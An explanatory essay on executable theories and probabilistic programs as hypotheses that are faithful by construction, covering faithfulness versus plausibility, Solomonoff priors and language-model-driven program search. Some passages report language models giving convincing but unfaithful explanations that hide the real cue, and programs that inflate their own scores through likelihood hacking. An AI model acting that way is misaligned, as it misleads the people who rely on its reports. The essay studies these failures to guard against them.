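# Executable theories as hypotheses that are faithful by construction

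## Hypotheses that run as programs, and what it means to be faithful

An executable theory is a hypothesis written as computer code, so running the code produces the hypothesis's predictions. Scientists have used executable theories for decades, in climate models and epidemic simulations. AI researchers have become more interested in them because large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots, can now write the programs, and because it is hard to tell how a neural network reaches a prediction when it makes one directly.

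Suppose a neural network has learned from a table of measurements to predict how long a stone takes to fall from a given height. Given a height of 20 metres, it outputs 2.0 seconds, along with a theory that the time grows with the square root of the height. The network produces both through learned arithmetic, and nothing forces the number to follow from the theory. The network may have reached 2.0 by interpolating between two nearby measurements. In that case the theory is correct physics but doesn't describe how the network got the number, and anyone who uses it to predict the network's output for 2,000 metres could be badly wrong.

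The alternative is to make the theory do the predicting:

```
def fall_time(height):
    return (2 * height / 9.8) ** 0.5
```

This returns 2.02 seconds for an input of 20 and 20.2 seconds for an input of 2,000. The formula on the page is the whole computation, so the prediction always follows from the stated theory.

### Faithful, plausible, true

An explanation is *faithful* if it describes the computation that produced the output. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, complained that researchers kept confusing faithfulness with *plausibility*, which is how convincing people find an explanation. Both differ from *truth*, which is whether the explanation matches the world.

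The program's formula can be faithful even when it is false, whereas the falling-stone network may have printed a true sentence that was unfaithful. For a stone dropped 20 metres on the Moon, the program still returns 2.0 seconds, while the real stone takes about 5. The formula is false on the Moon, but it is still exactly how the program got 2.0. It is also plausible, since many readers will know it from school and may not notice that 9.8 is the strength of gravity on Earth.

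An explanation can also be convincing without being faithful. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju, 2024) gives an example in the style of experiments that Turpin and colleagues ran in 2023. A language model has to judge whether "David Silva took a throw in" is a plausible sentence. When option B means "plausible", the model picks B and explains that throw-ins are a common feature of football. When the experimenter swaps the labels so that B means "implausible", the model picks B again, but now explains that goalkeepers or defenders usually take throws, unlike a midfielder such as Silva. Each explanation reads well enough on its own, but neither mentions the labels, which were the only thing that changed.

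Jacovi and Goldberg worried that a judge who sees a prediction that an offender will reoffend, together with a convincing explanation, might take the explanation for the real basis of the prediction. They also argued that asking people cannot settle whether an explanation is faithful, because people who already understood the model would not need the explanation. As an example, they imagined a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users would do better with these highlights, because they would know to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the system decides.

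### Explained afterwards, read beforehand, or simply run

Often a network makes a prediction first and generates an explanation afterwards. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper on these self-explanations, discusses the point that a language model generates the explanation by the same process as the answer, without access to information about how that process went. Asking for an explanation may also change the answer.

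Researchers can therefore only test self-explanations from outside. Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, used consistency checks. For instance, if a model names the words that determined its classification of a text, the experimenter can remove those words and see whether the classification changes. They found that faithfulness depends on the kind of explanation, the model and the task, and concluded that self-explanations should not be trusted in general. The lack of ground truth also makes it hard to train models to explain themselves more faithfully. Without genuine examples of faithful explanations, *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) had to construct "pseudo-faithful" ones for its training data.

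A post-hoc explanation can be unfaithful even when it is written as code. An analyst can fit a decision tree to a network's outputs and report its *fidelity*, the share of cases in which the tree and the network agree. But even if they agree every time, the tree did not produce the network's outputs. Agreement proves faithfulness only under what Jacovi and Goldberg call the model assumption, that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. Sorting programs are a counterexample, because two of them can return the same ordered list by different methods.

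A network can instead write down its theory and read it before answering. Chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a language model writes out intermediate steps before its answer, works roughly this way. Agarwal and colleagues describe two tests, devised by Lanham and colleagues in 2023, of whether the answer depends on those steps. Researchers cut the written reasoning off midway or insert mistakes into it, then see whether the final answer changes. If it doesn't, the model probably didn't need the written reasoning to reach its answer.

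*Multi-Step Reasoning with Large Language Models, a Survey* (2024) reports that the results varied widely and that larger models tended to be less faithful. The experimenters' forum post, *Measuring and Improving the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, is more hopeful, emphasising that the reasoning can be quite faithful for certain combinations of task and model size. These models date from 2023 or earlier, so the pattern may well have changed. The structural problem remains, because a network that is given the question as well as its own theory can always answer from the question. *PINTO* (2022) added a term to the training objective to make the answering network rely on the written rationale, and reported higher faithfulness. Even with this training, faithfulness is a matter of degree and has to be measured.

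The last option removes the network from the final step. A *generator*, usually a language model, writes a program, and a *solver* (an interpreter, a logic engine or a planner) runs it and returns the answer. Such a system is *faithful by construction*, meaning that it computes its output from the stated theory alone, so nobody needs to test afterwards whether the output agrees with the theory.

The guarantee of faithfulness holds even when the program is wrong, but the literature sometimes conflates faithfulness with correctness. *Logic-LM* (2023), in which a language model translates a logic puzzle into symbols for a solver, describes its reasoning as "guaranteed to be faithful as long as the problem formulation is correct". By the definition above, that condition is unnecessary. If the language model mistranslates the puzzle, the solver's answer still follows from the formulation it was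 given. The reasoning is faithful, but it is incorrect because it answers the wrong puzzle.

Jacovi and Goldberg warned that "inherently interpretable" is only a claim until someone verifies it. They pointed to attention weights, the numbers that set how strongly a network draws on each word, which researchers had treated as a built-in explanation until later work cast doubt on them. They also doubted that strictly faithful interpretation would ever arrive, because an interpretation only approximates the model's reasoning and so loses information. That second argument doesn't apply to a program that the system actually runs, since the program doesn't approximate anything else in the system. The first still applies to the path from the solver to the user, where someone should check that no network alters the output.

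### Where the phrase comes from

The phrase "faithful by construction" was in use before language models wrote programs. *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (Jain, Pinter and colleagues, 2020) applied it to text classifiers, such as a network that labels a film review positive or negative. The classifier sees only a snippet of the text, and that snippet serves as the explanation. Lei and colleagues had built a system on this principle in 2016, but they trained the snippet-picker and the classifier jointly, which is unstable because picking words is an all-or-nothing choice.

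Jain and colleagues split the job into separate stages:

1. A first network learns to classify whole documents. Its only use is to supply an importance score for each word.
2. An extractor turns the scores into a snippet, by keeping either the highest-scoring words or the highest-scoring unbroken span. In the main experiments this left 10 to 30% of the document.
3. A second classifier trains, and later predicts, on the snippets alone.

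The importance scores can be quite unfaithful to the first network. The guarantee of faithfulness covers only the second classifier, and it holds because the snippet was the only text that classifier received.

The loss in accuracy varied with the length of the text. On long film reviews, the best version scored 0.94 on macro F1, a standard accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1, against 0.95 for a network given the full text. On sentiment in single sentences, it scored 0.81 against 0.90. The larger drop is not surprising, since a fifth of a 17-word sentence is about three words.

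A user study then showed that faithfulness and plausibility are only loosely related. Jain and colleagues asked people to classify documents from the snippets alone. On film reviews, people reached 92% accuracy with unbroken snippets. On a reading-comprehension task they reached 69%, compared with 65% for randomly chosen spans and 87% for passages that human annotators had picked. The machine's snippets were just as faithful on this task as on the film reviews, but they helped people little more than random spans did.

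This design shows *which words* the classifier used, but how it used them stays hidden inside a neural network, as Jain and colleagues acknowledge. An executable theory also opens the steps from theory to answer to inspection, because a solver carries them out by following published rules. *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues, 2023) applied the phrase to a system with a solver. The abstract of its first version, from January 2023, describes a "faithful-by-construction framework" in which a language model translates a question into a chain of symbols and a deterministic solver works out the answer.

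### Programs as hypotheses about the world

In a pipeline like that, the program is disposable because it is written for one question. In the blog post *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio suggested a broader use for programs. An AI system could represent its hypotheses about the world as programs, since they can express any computable function, and it should hold many of these hypotheses at once, with a weight on each.

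The weights start from brevity. If *L* is the length of hypothesis *H* in bits, in some fixed language, its weight before any data arrive could be proportional to 2⁻ᴸ. Every extra bit halves it. Once there are data *D*, Bayes' rule gives

P(H | D) ∝ P(H) × P(D | H)

where the last factor is the probability that *H* assigns to what was observed. So a program of 110 bits starts out 1,024 times lighter than one of 100 bits, and overtakes it only by making the data more than 1,024 times as probable.

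Bengio keeps many hypotheses because several causal accounts can fit the same observations, even infinitely many, if nobody has intervened to tell the accounts apart. A system that settles on one account will sometimes be confidently wrong. Keeping all the plausible ones would let it refuse any action that at least one of them predicts will cause serious harm. Computing the hypotheses' weights exactly is intractable, so Bengio proposes estimating them with neural networks, but faithfulness is then no longer guaranteed by construction.

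He also expected the hypotheses to be fairly readable. A few discrete statements take few bits, so a preference for brevity should favour them, and known human theories take especially few because a program can in effect cite the paper. This seems only half right, because the shortest program that fits some data can be cryptic, like heavily compressed code. Besides brevity, he proposed a separate training pressure towards hypotheses that survive translation into ordinary language and back. He accepted that in some cases only the concepts in a theory will be interpretable, and not the relations between them.

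Executable theories appeal to safety researchers mostly because people can inspect a theory before they rely on it. A reader can see the branches of a program that no test has reached, while testing a network shows only how it behaves on the inputs tried. Jain and colleagues mention the worry that a model may be exploiting a sensitive feature such as gender. In a readable program, a reviewer can look for that variable, though a proxy for it would be harder to spot. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a design called Scientist AI with the same hope. One component generates theories to explain data, and another answers questions. In a later interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio described his approach more broadly as building honesty into an AI by changing how it is trained.

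In exchange, such theories may be limited in what they can express and how much they can cover. Bengio's post gives quantum physics as an example of the first limit. The laws can be stated briefly, but nobody can tractably solve them for more than a few atoms, so chemists work with approximations, some of them purely numerical. A program can be short, legible and correct, and still be useless for the prediction somebody needs. Other regularities may have no short, legible form. Jacovi and Goldberg noted that nobody knows which of a model's decisions map onto human-readable concepts.

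Coverage is the more common problem. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists as one weakness of solver-based methods that translating a problem into symbols can lose information and make the problem unsolvable. *Symbolic-Neural Soft-Logic Reasoning* (2026), a more recent system of this kind, still includes a mechanism for relaxing the logic when the translation goes wrong or the question has no unique answer. The falling-stone program accepts only a height, so it cannot represent a question about a feather or a stone thrown downwards. A large neural network would return some answer to either question, quite possibly a good one, but with no guarantee about where the answer came from.

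## How a probabilistic program makes and scores a prediction

The falling-stone program returns 2.02 seconds for a drop of 20 metres. If a stopwatch shows 2.05, the theory, taken literally, gave that reading a probability of zero. Bayes' rule would then eliminate the theory, along with every other theory that leaves out measurement error. A theory therefore has to assign a probability to each possible observation before it can be scored against data.

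A *probabilistic program* makes and scores a prediction with two operations added to an ordinary programming language. `sample` draws a random value for something the theory leaves unknown. `observe` takes a measured value and computes how probable the theory makes it. *An Introduction to Probabilistic Programming* (van de Meent, Paige and colleagues, 2018) points out that almost every language can already draw random numbers. Ordinary languages lack `observe` and the machinery for working backwards from observations to unknowns.

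### One run of a program

Suppose a coin has landed heads three times, written as 1, 1, 1. Program A is the theory that the coin is fair. Program B is the theory that the coin has some fixed bias, which could be anything from 0 to 1. Each program returns the probability of heads on the next flip.

```
def program_A():
    for flip in [1, 1, 1]:
        observe(bernoulli(0.5), flip)
    return 0.5

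def program_B():
    bias = sample(uniform(0, 1))
    for flip in [1, 1, 1]:
        observe(bernoulli(bias), flip)
    return bias
```

Here `bernoulli(0.5)` is a coin flip with a 0.5 chance of heads. A run of program B starts with a score of 0. The `sample` line draws a bias, say 0.7. Each `observe` line then adds the logarithm of the probability of heads, which is log 0.7, or about −0.36. After three flips the score is −1.07, and the run returns 0.7. Undoing the logarithm gives the run's *weight*, 0.7³ = 0.343. (Programs add logarithms because the product of thousands of probabilities would be too small for a computer to store.) Three possible runs look like this:

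| Bias drawn | Score after flip 1 | After flip 2 | After flip 3 | Weight | Value returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | −0.36 | −0.71 | −1.07 | 0.343 | 0.7 |
| 0.2 | −1.61 | −3.22 | −4.83 | 0.008 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | −0.11 | −0.21 | −0.32 | 0.729 | 0.9 |

Only the `sample` line makes random choices. *Probabilistic Programming with Programmable Variational Inference* (2024) defines `observe` as making no random choice and only rescaling the run. Once the list of random choices, called the *execution trace*, is known, the rest of the run is deterministic, as *Applications of Probabilistic Programming* (2016) notes. Anyone with the trace can therefore replay the run and get the same score.

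*Paradoxes of Probabilistic Programming* (2021) gives a more intuitive way to read `observe` when the data are discrete. At each `observe` line, the program flips a simulated coin and abandons the run unless the result matches the recorded flip. A run with a bias of 0.7 matches all three recorded flips and finishes 34.3% of the time, which equals its weight. Abandoning runs is much more wasteful than weighting them, though. With twenty recorded flips, only about one run of program A in a million would finish.

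### Scoring the whole program

A single run scores a single guess about the bias. The score of the program as a whole is its *marginal likelihood*, the probability it gives to the data *D* averaged over its unknowns θ:

P(D) = ∫ P(D | θ) P(θ) dθ

Program A has no unknowns, so its marginal likelihood is ½ × ½ × ½ = 1/8. Program B's marginal likelihood is the average of b³ over every bias *b* from 0 to 1, and this integral equals 1/4. When such an integral is too hard to solve, the average weight of many runs gives an unbiased estimate. The three runs in the table average 0.36, which is a poor estimate of 0.25, but the average of thousands of runs would be close.

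Program B fits three heads better than program A does, but its flexibility makes it give mixed sequences a lower probability. Three flips can come out in eight ways, and the probabilities a program gives to them have to add up to 1. Program A gives each sequence 1/8. Program B gives 1/4 to three heads, 1/4 to three tails, and 1/12 to each of the six mixed sequences. If the coin had landed heads, heads, tails, program A would have scored higher. Averaging over the unknown bias already penalizes flexibility, so no separate penalty has to be added by hand.

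Probabilistic languages typically also have a `score` operation, which adds an arbitrary number to the running total. *Likelihood Hacking in Probabilistic Program Synthesis* (Karwowski, Kaddar and colleagues, 2026) describes legitimate uses for it, such as encoding expert knowledge. But it can also make the eight probabilities sum to more than 1, and the program then reports a false score.

### From the score to a prediction

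Dividing by the marginal likelihood turns the weights into a *posterior*, the distribution of the unknowns given the data:

P(θ | D) = P(D | θ) P(θ) / P(D)

For program B this is b³ ÷ ¼, or 4b³, which rises steeply as b approaches 1. After the flips, the probability that the bias is above 0.7 rises from 30% to 76%.

The prediction for new data averages over this posterior:

P(next | D) = ∫ P(next | θ, D) P(θ | D) dθ

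The integral of b × 4b³ is 4/5, so program B predicts heads with probability 0.8. The weighted average of the three runs in the table is 0.83. A quicker way to get the exact answer is to divide the probability program B assigns to four heads, 1/5, by the probability it assigns to three, 1/4.

These integrals are unusually easy to solve. Van de Meent and colleagues explain that most posteriors have no simple formula, and exact answers can take too much computation, so practical systems usually approximate them.

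### Weighing the two programs

The two programs now compete under the length-based prior, 2⁻ᴸ for a program of *L* bits. Assume that program B is one bit longer than program A. Then:

- Program A ends with 2⁻ᴸ × 1/8.
- Program B ends with 2⁻⁽ᴸ⁺¹⁾ × 1/4, which is also 2⁻ᴸ × 1/8.

Program B's better fit exactly offsets the penalty for its extra bit, so each program gets half the posterior weight. The combined prediction is ½ × 0.5 + ½ × 0.8 = 0.65.

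| Number | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| 1/8 | The three `observe` calls in program A, each with 0.5 |
| 1/4 | The `uniform(0, 1)` in program B, and its three `observe` calls |
| 0.5 | The `return` line of program A |
| 0.8 | The `return` line of program B, averaged over its weighted runs |
| ½ and ½ | The two marginal likelihoods, and the one-bit difference in the prior |
| 0.65 | The two predictions and the two weights |

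Because the programs are faithful by construction, someone who thinks a probability of 0.65 is too high can look for the line they disagree with. If they find `uniform(0, 1)` implausible because most coins are close to fair, they could replace it with `beta(10, 10)`, which is concentrated around one half. If the program's length stays the same, program B's marginal likelihood falls to 1/7, its prediction to 0.57, and the combined prediction to 0.52.

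New data change the weights in the same traceable way. In the original example, a fourth head would multiply program A's weight by 0.5 and program B's by 0.8, leaving them at 38% and 62%. A tail would multiply them by 0.5 and 0.2, leaving them at 71% and 29%.

The single bit is the most questionable number here because it comes from the language used to write the theories, not from the coin or the theories themselves. If program B were ten bits longer than program A, it would need 14 heads in a row to overtake it. At eight bits per printed character, the extra line in program B adds more than 200 bits, so it would need more than 200 heads in a row. Counting printed characters is an absurd way to measure length, but someone would still have to choose a better one.

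### Where the length-based prior comes from

The idea goes back to the American researcher Ray Solomonoff. Solomonoff (1964), in *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I*, based the prior probability of a sequence on the lengths of the inputs that make a universal Turing machine, an idealised general-purpose computer, print it. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* describes the same prior as a lottery. Feed the machine fair coin flips instead of a program. The chance that the flips spell out one particular program of *L* bits is 2⁻ᴸ, so the prior probability of some data *x* is the chance that random code prints it:

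M(x) = Σ 2⁻ˡ⁽ᵖ⁾, summed over every program *p* whose output begins with *x*

where l(p) is the program's length in bits. *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) adds the condition that keeps the sum from exceeding 1, which is that no valid program may be the beginning of another. To predict the next symbol, divide M of the longer sequence by M of the sequence so far, just as with the 1/5 and 1/4 above.

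A predictor's *log loss* is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. If a program has a starting weight of *w*, the mixture's total log loss exceeds that program's by at most −log *w*, on any data and for any length of time. *Solomonoff induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) proves this in two lines. For an *L*-bit program with *w* = 2⁻ᴸ, the difference is at most *L* bits.

In the coin example, the starting weights of programs A and B are 2/3 and 1/3 when scaled to add up to 1, so the mixture gives three heads a probability of 1/6. Its loss is 2.58 bits, compared with 2 bits for program B alone. The difference of 0.58 bits is within program B's limit of log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits.

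But nobody can compute the full mixture over all programs. Sterkenburg gives a version of the philosopher Hilary Putnam's argument that no computable predictor can learn every computable pattern. For any computable predictor, a computer can generate a sequence by always choosing a next bit to which the predictor gives a probability of at most one half, and the predictor never learns this sequence. A real system therefore has to use a limited set of candidate programs, which it first has to find.

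The choice of universal machine is also a problem. Any universal machine can imitate any other with a translator of fixed length, so switching machines changes program lengths by at most a constant. Defenders of the prior take this as a sign of objectivity, but Sterkenburg objects that for any particular sequence, the choice of machine can make the difference as large as you like. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) argues that using computable approximations doesn't help, because different approximations don't always converge on the same predictions.

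Sterkenburg also doubts that simplicity contributes to the mixture's success. The mixture succeeds because every program gets some positive weight, and many priors unrelated to brevity would also ensure that. This seems right about the guarantee. For a small set of readable theories, the length-based prior is better seen as a declared assumption. It isn't neutral, but anyone can see it and recompute the answer with a different prior.

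### Regressions, equations and simulators in one form

`sample` and `observe` place hardly any restrictions on the code between them. The falling-stone theory can therefore become a probabilistic program that treats the strength of gravity as unknown:

```
def falling_stone(measurements):
    g = sample(uniform(0, 30))
    for height, time in measurements:
        observe(normal((2 * height / g) ** 0.5, 0.1), time)
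    return g
```

The `normal` allows for stopwatch errors of about 0.1 seconds. Given drops timed on the Moon, the posterior for *g* would gather around 1.6, so the theory that was false there in its original form can now adapt. (Time is continuous, so `observe` uses a probability density, which depends on the units. Two programs can only be compared if they observe the same quantities in the same units.)

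This program is a regression, a curve fitted to data. To include air resistance, a programmer would replace the square-root formula with a call to a numerical solver, which would turn the program into a differential-equation model and leave the `sample` line unchanged. A causal diagram can be written as a program with one line for each variable, which refers to that variable's causes.

The probabilistic program can also be a simulator. Van de Meent and colleagues describe programs that generate Captchas, the distorted text that websites use to keep out bots. Conditioning such a program on a real Captcha image gives a distribution over the hidden text. For one noisy image, the posterior was split between "aG8BPY" and "aG8RPY", which a person couldn't tell apart either. They also mention a plan to do the same with the simulators physicists use for the Large Hadron Collider.

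*A Compilation Target for Probabilistic Programming Languages* (2014) shows that any data-generating process that can be written in C with random choices can be expressed as draws and observations. Directed diagrams, the older way to write such models, use arrows to join a fixed number of variables. A program can loop or call itself a random number of times, so it can track objects without knowing in advance how many there are. *A New Approach to Probabilistic Programming Inference* (2015) therefore describes the models that probabilistic programming languages can express as a superset of all directed diagrams.

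Church, a language from 2008, introduced this generality. In *Church*, Goodman, Mansinghka and colleagues (2012) built the language on Lisp, a long-established programming language, and added a `query` operation that samples from any program subject to any condition. The simplest version of `query`, which takes five lines of Church, runs the program, checks the condition, and tries again if the condition fails. Goodman and colleagues conceded that this flexibility makes inference require much more computation, and that their implementation was too slow for typical machine-learning work.

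Today's working languages strike different compromises. Stan comes from statistics and has a restricted syntax, which makes programs easier to check before they run. PyMC and Pyro work inside Python, and Gen, which works inside the language Julia, lets users program the inference method as well as the model. Karwowski and colleagues use a PyMC version of program B as their example of an honest program. An equivalent one takes three lines:

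```
with pm.Model():
    bias = pm.Uniform('bias', 0, 1)
    pm.Bernoulli('flips', bias, observed=[1, 1, 1])
```

The word `observed` turns what would otherwise be a random draw into an observation.

### Changing a line to simulate an intervention

Goodman and colleagues' first example is a causal one. The grass is wet, so did it rain, or was the sprinkler on? Here is a simplified version with invented probabilities:

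```
rain = sample(bernoulli(0.2))
sprinkler = sample(bernoulli(0.3))
wet = rain or sprinkler
```

The grass is wet with probability 0.44. Conditioning on wet grass raises the probability of rain from 0.2 to 0.2 ÷ 0.44, or about 0.45.

We can simulate someone soaking the lawn with a hose by replacing the last line with `wet = True` and running the program again. The probability of rain stays at 0.2 because hosing a lawn doesn't affect the weather. Wet grass is usually evidence about what caused it, but it is no evidence of rain if we know someone wet it with a hose. The edit captures this difference because the program computes `wet` from `rain`, not `rain` from `wet`.

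A program can fit the data perfectly and get this wrong:

```
wet = sample(bernoulli(0.44))
rain = sample(bernoulli(5/11 if wet else 0))
sprinkler = sample(bernoulli((0.3 if rain else 1) if wet else 0))
```

This version gives every combination of rain, sprinkler and wet grass the same probability as the first, so the two have equal marginal likelihoods on any passively observed data. But changing its first line to `wet = True` raises the probability of rain to 5/11, which wrongly implies that wetting the grass with a hose makes rain more likely.

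The length-based prior favours the first program because the backwards one needs extra numbers and conditions to reproduce the same pattern. That is at best a hint about which way the causes run, and it depends on the language the programs are written in, as any measure of program length does. An experiment gives much better evidence. If someone hosed the lawn at random and recorded the weather, the backwards program's score would be far behind after a few dozen days. Even before the experiment, a reader who knows how lawns get wet can see the mistake in the program's first two lines.

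## How the programs are found, and whether the right one is found

Comparing two coin programs takes only a few lines of arithmetic once they are written. Most questions have no short list of candidate programs, so a search has to generate promising ones as well as score them. Recent systems use a language model to generate the programs and an inference engine, which is software that runs probabilistic programs, to score them.

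### The search loop

1. The generator reads the data so far and writes several candidate programs.
2. The inference engine runs each candidate and weights it by its prior times the probability it gives to the data.
3. The system drops candidates with low weights, or has the generator revise them.
4. When new data arrive, the loop starts again from the surviving candidates.

At any point, the result is a pool of weighted programs. The system predicts by running every program and taking the weighted average of their outputs. The generator plays no part in prediction, so the prediction is faithful to the pool by construction, regardless of how the programs entered it.

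*Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code* (Piriyakulkij, Acquaviva and colleagues, 2026) runs this loop with *sequential Monte Carlo*, a statistical method that keeps a limited number of guesses, called particles, and updates them as data arrive one at a time. Each particle here pairs an English description of a hypothesis with a Python function that implements it, both written by GPT-4. Shorter descriptions get a higher prior, and the likelihood comes from running the function.

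One of their tasks is a game in which players see some numbers from a hidden category and guess which other numbers between 1 and 100 belong to it. Suppose the pool contains two hypotheses, "numbers around thirty" (coded as 25 to 35) and "multiples of three". Both descriptions are three words long, so they start with equal weights. If we allow a 1% chance that any example is a mistake, a hypothesis multiplies its weight by 0.99 for each number that fits and by 0.01 for each number that doesn't. The shares then change like this:

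| Number shown | Numbers around thirty | Multiples of three |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 50% | 50% |
| 31 | 99% | 1% |
| 33 | 99% | 1% |
| 24 | 50% | 50% |
| 21 | 1% | 99% |
| 36 | 0.01% | 99.99% |
| 39 | 0.0001% | 99.9999% |

These are the exact Bayesian weights for the two hypotheses. The final row would be the same if the numbers came in any other order, because the order of multiplication doesn't matter.

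Sequential Monte Carlo only approximates these weights, because it regularly *resamples*. It draws a new pool from the old one, and each draw picks a hypothesis with probability equal to its share. Strong hypotheses end up with several copies and weak ones usually with none, so computation goes to the hypotheses that still look promising. But if the system redraws a pool of 20 just after the number 31, "multiples of three" has an 82% chance of disappearing. Even if later numbers support it, it can return only if the generator proposes it again. To make that possible, Piriyakulkij and colleagues show GPT-4 the new example and all the hypotheses from the previous pool, and ask for new ones.

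Standard sequential Monte Carlo also divides each hypothesis's weight by the probability of proposing it, so that hypotheses don't gain extra weight just from being proposed more often. This probability is awkward to calculate for a language model. The researchers avoid calculating it by treating the proposals as a list of equally likely entries, which makes the correction cancel out. How likely GPT-4 is to propose a hypothesis therefore affects whether the hypothesis gets onto the list, but not its weight once there.

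### How well the loop works

People are also sensitive to the order of the examples. If they see 30, 31 and 33 first, they tend to settle on numbers around thirty and keep that rule even after seeing many more multiples of three. If 31 comes late, they settle on multiples of three and ignore the 31. The system reproduced both patterns. People who had to memorise three other numbers while playing stuck to their first idea more strongly, and the system did the same when the researchers cut its pool from 70 particles to 20. The toy example suggests why, since a hypothesis with a 1% share has a 49% chance of dropping out of a pool of 70 but an 82% chance with a pool of 20.

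Piriyakulkij and colleagues want to model human thinking, so they count it as a success when the system makes the mistakes people make. Those mistakes are a defect in a system that is supposed to find the correct theory.

Their largest test used 250 hidden rules that turn one list of numbers into another. An earlier system, which used a programming language designed for the task, searched up to 500,000 programs for each new example. The new system made five proposals and still predicted people's accuracy on the rules far better. It also best tracked people's progress from example to example on 70 of the 100 easier rules. The comparison somewhat favors the new system, since its five proposals draw on what GPT-4 had already learned from a huge amount of human writing.

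The pool can also guide the choice of experiments. The *expected information gain* of an experiment ξ is how far its result *e* would shift the weights on average:

gain(ξ) = E[ KL( P(h | D, e) ‖ P(h | D) ) ]

where KL is a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. When the two number hypotheses have equal weights, asking whether 28 belongs to the category would gain 0.92 bits, because 28 is near thirty but isn't a multiple of three. Asking about 27 would gain nothing, because it fits both.

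The researchers tested this on Zendo, a game in which players build arrangements of coloured shapes to discover a hidden rule. After seven rounds of experiments, players classified eight new arrangements. The system predicted their answers better than a Bayesian model built specifically for this dataset, but past a certain point, more computation made its predictions worse.

In another test, the system was a shopping assistant that asked questions to work out which product a customer wanted. The researchers couldn't generally write a Python function for how well a given shampoo fits a customer's answers, so they had a language model supply the probability. The assistant's questions were more informative than those ordinary prompting produced. But because the probabilities came from inside a neural network, this version was no longer faithful by construction.

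*Model Discovery Agent* (Murphy, 2026) applies a similar loop to scientific models, including models of chemical reaction rates, blood glucose and a simulated neuron. A language model proposes the models, and the system chooses experiments by the value of the information they would provide. Murphy reports that the system needs less data than the baselines and produces models that are interpretable and predict well.

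### From hand-built languages to language models

Researchers were searching for programs before language models existed. In 2015 Lake and colleagues represented handwritten characters as probabilistic programs that draw pen strokes, and their model could learn a new character from a single example. In 2019 Saad and colleagues used Bayesian inference to build probabilistic programs in restricted languages, with a grammar that gave each possible program a probability. Systems like these typically needed experts to design the language and the search method, which made the search manageable but limited the theories the system could find.

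A language model can write in a general-purpose language and draw on what it has read about the subject. In 2024 Li and colleagues used one copy of GPT-4 to propose statistical models and another to criticise them. But language models often write probabilistic programs that crash or specify the wrong model. In *RefineStat*, Kanda, Ugare and Misailovic (2025) give the example of a language model that writes `sigma=sigma**2`, which supplies a variance where PyMC expects a standard deviation. The program may well run, but its predictions will be faithful to a hypothesis that nobody intended.

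RefineStat deals with such errors in two stages. In the first, a checker tests each statement as a small language model writes the program. It checks that the statement is grammatical, that the distributions it uses exist, that their parameters have valid names and values, and that each variable is defined before it is used. If a statement fails, the language model rewrites only that statement. The checker catches a parameter called `sd` that should be `sigma`, but `sigma**2` in place of `sigma` would pass because it is still a positive number.

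The second stage runs the finished program and applies seven diagnostics. Most of them check the sampler that estimates the posterior. For example, independent runs of the sampler should agree, which is indicated by a statistic called R-hat being close to 1. If the program passes fewer than five diagnostics, RefineStat keeps the prior and has the language model rewrite the likelihood, the part that connects the unknowns to the data. After a set number of failed attempts, the model rewrites the prior as well. RefineStat then returns the passing program with the highest *leave-one-out score*, which is a sum of log probabilities that measures how well the program predicts each observation when fitted to the others.

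At its best, RefineStat got 50% of programs to run, compared with 11% for the same small models without constraints and 21% with grammar checks alone. One 7-billion-parameter model produced a valid program for each of the five test datasets with RefineStat, but for none of them on its own.

The diagnostics matter because a broken program can have an excellent score. On one simulated dataset, an unconstrained model's program scored −22 and RefineStat's scored −152. But the first program had an R-hat of 4.13, which means that its sampler's runs disagreed badly and the −22 couldn't be trusted. (Training the generator to maximise such scores would give it a reason to produce misleading ones.)

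RefineStat's best programs were sometimes as good as those written by experts. On a dataset of peregrine falcon numbers, it scored −114, close to the expert program's −113 and far above the −173 of Li and colleagues' system. But on dugong lengths, it scored 8 against the expert program's 22. The scores are logarithmic, so the expert's program gave the left-out measurements over a million times more probability, though Kanda and colleagues call RefineStat's score "slightly lower".

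### Hypotheses that nobody proposed

The weights in a pool are a posterior over only the programs that the generator proposed, not a full posterior, even though they add up to 1.

In the number game, "multiples of three" ended up with 99.9999% of the probability in the pool of hypotheses. That calculation contained no error, but the pool did not include "twenty to forty", another three-word description. "Twenty to forty" fits all seven numbers, whereas "multiples of three" fits only if 31 is treated as a mistake. When "twenty to forty" is added and the data stay the same, it gets 99% of the probability and "multiples of three" drops to 1%. The prediction for 22 changes from almost certainly outside the category to almost certainly inside it.

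In general, if the pool contains a share *c* of the full posterior, each weight in it is too large by a factor of 1/*c*. Here *c* was about 0.01. Nobody can calculate *c* in a real search, because that would require scoring all the missing programs. A small *c* can't be detected from the weights either, because they only compare the programs in the pool with one another. If every program in the pool fits badly, the least bad one can still get nearly all the weight.

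Missing hypotheses also distort the choice of experiments. Piriyakulkij and colleagues calculate information gain only over the hypotheses currently in the pool. In the number game, asking about 22 would immediately reveal the problem, but both hypotheses in the pool predict the same answer because 22 is neither near thirty nor a multiple of three. The calculated gain is therefore zero.

A larger pool of programs helps only if they express different ideas. The researchers avoided reasoning models, which developers train to produce a single best answer, because the search needs many plausible ones. They acknowledge that their system can't learn what the language model doesn't already understand. This limit is worrying for science, where the correct theory may be one that nobody has written down. RefineStat returns only one program, so its stated uncertainty doesn't include the chance that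 the program is the wrong one.

The problem also matters for safety. Bengio proposes refusing any action that a plausible hypothesis predicts will cause serious harm, but this can't work if nobody has proposed the hypothesis that predicts the harm.

### Accurate predictions from the wrong mechanism

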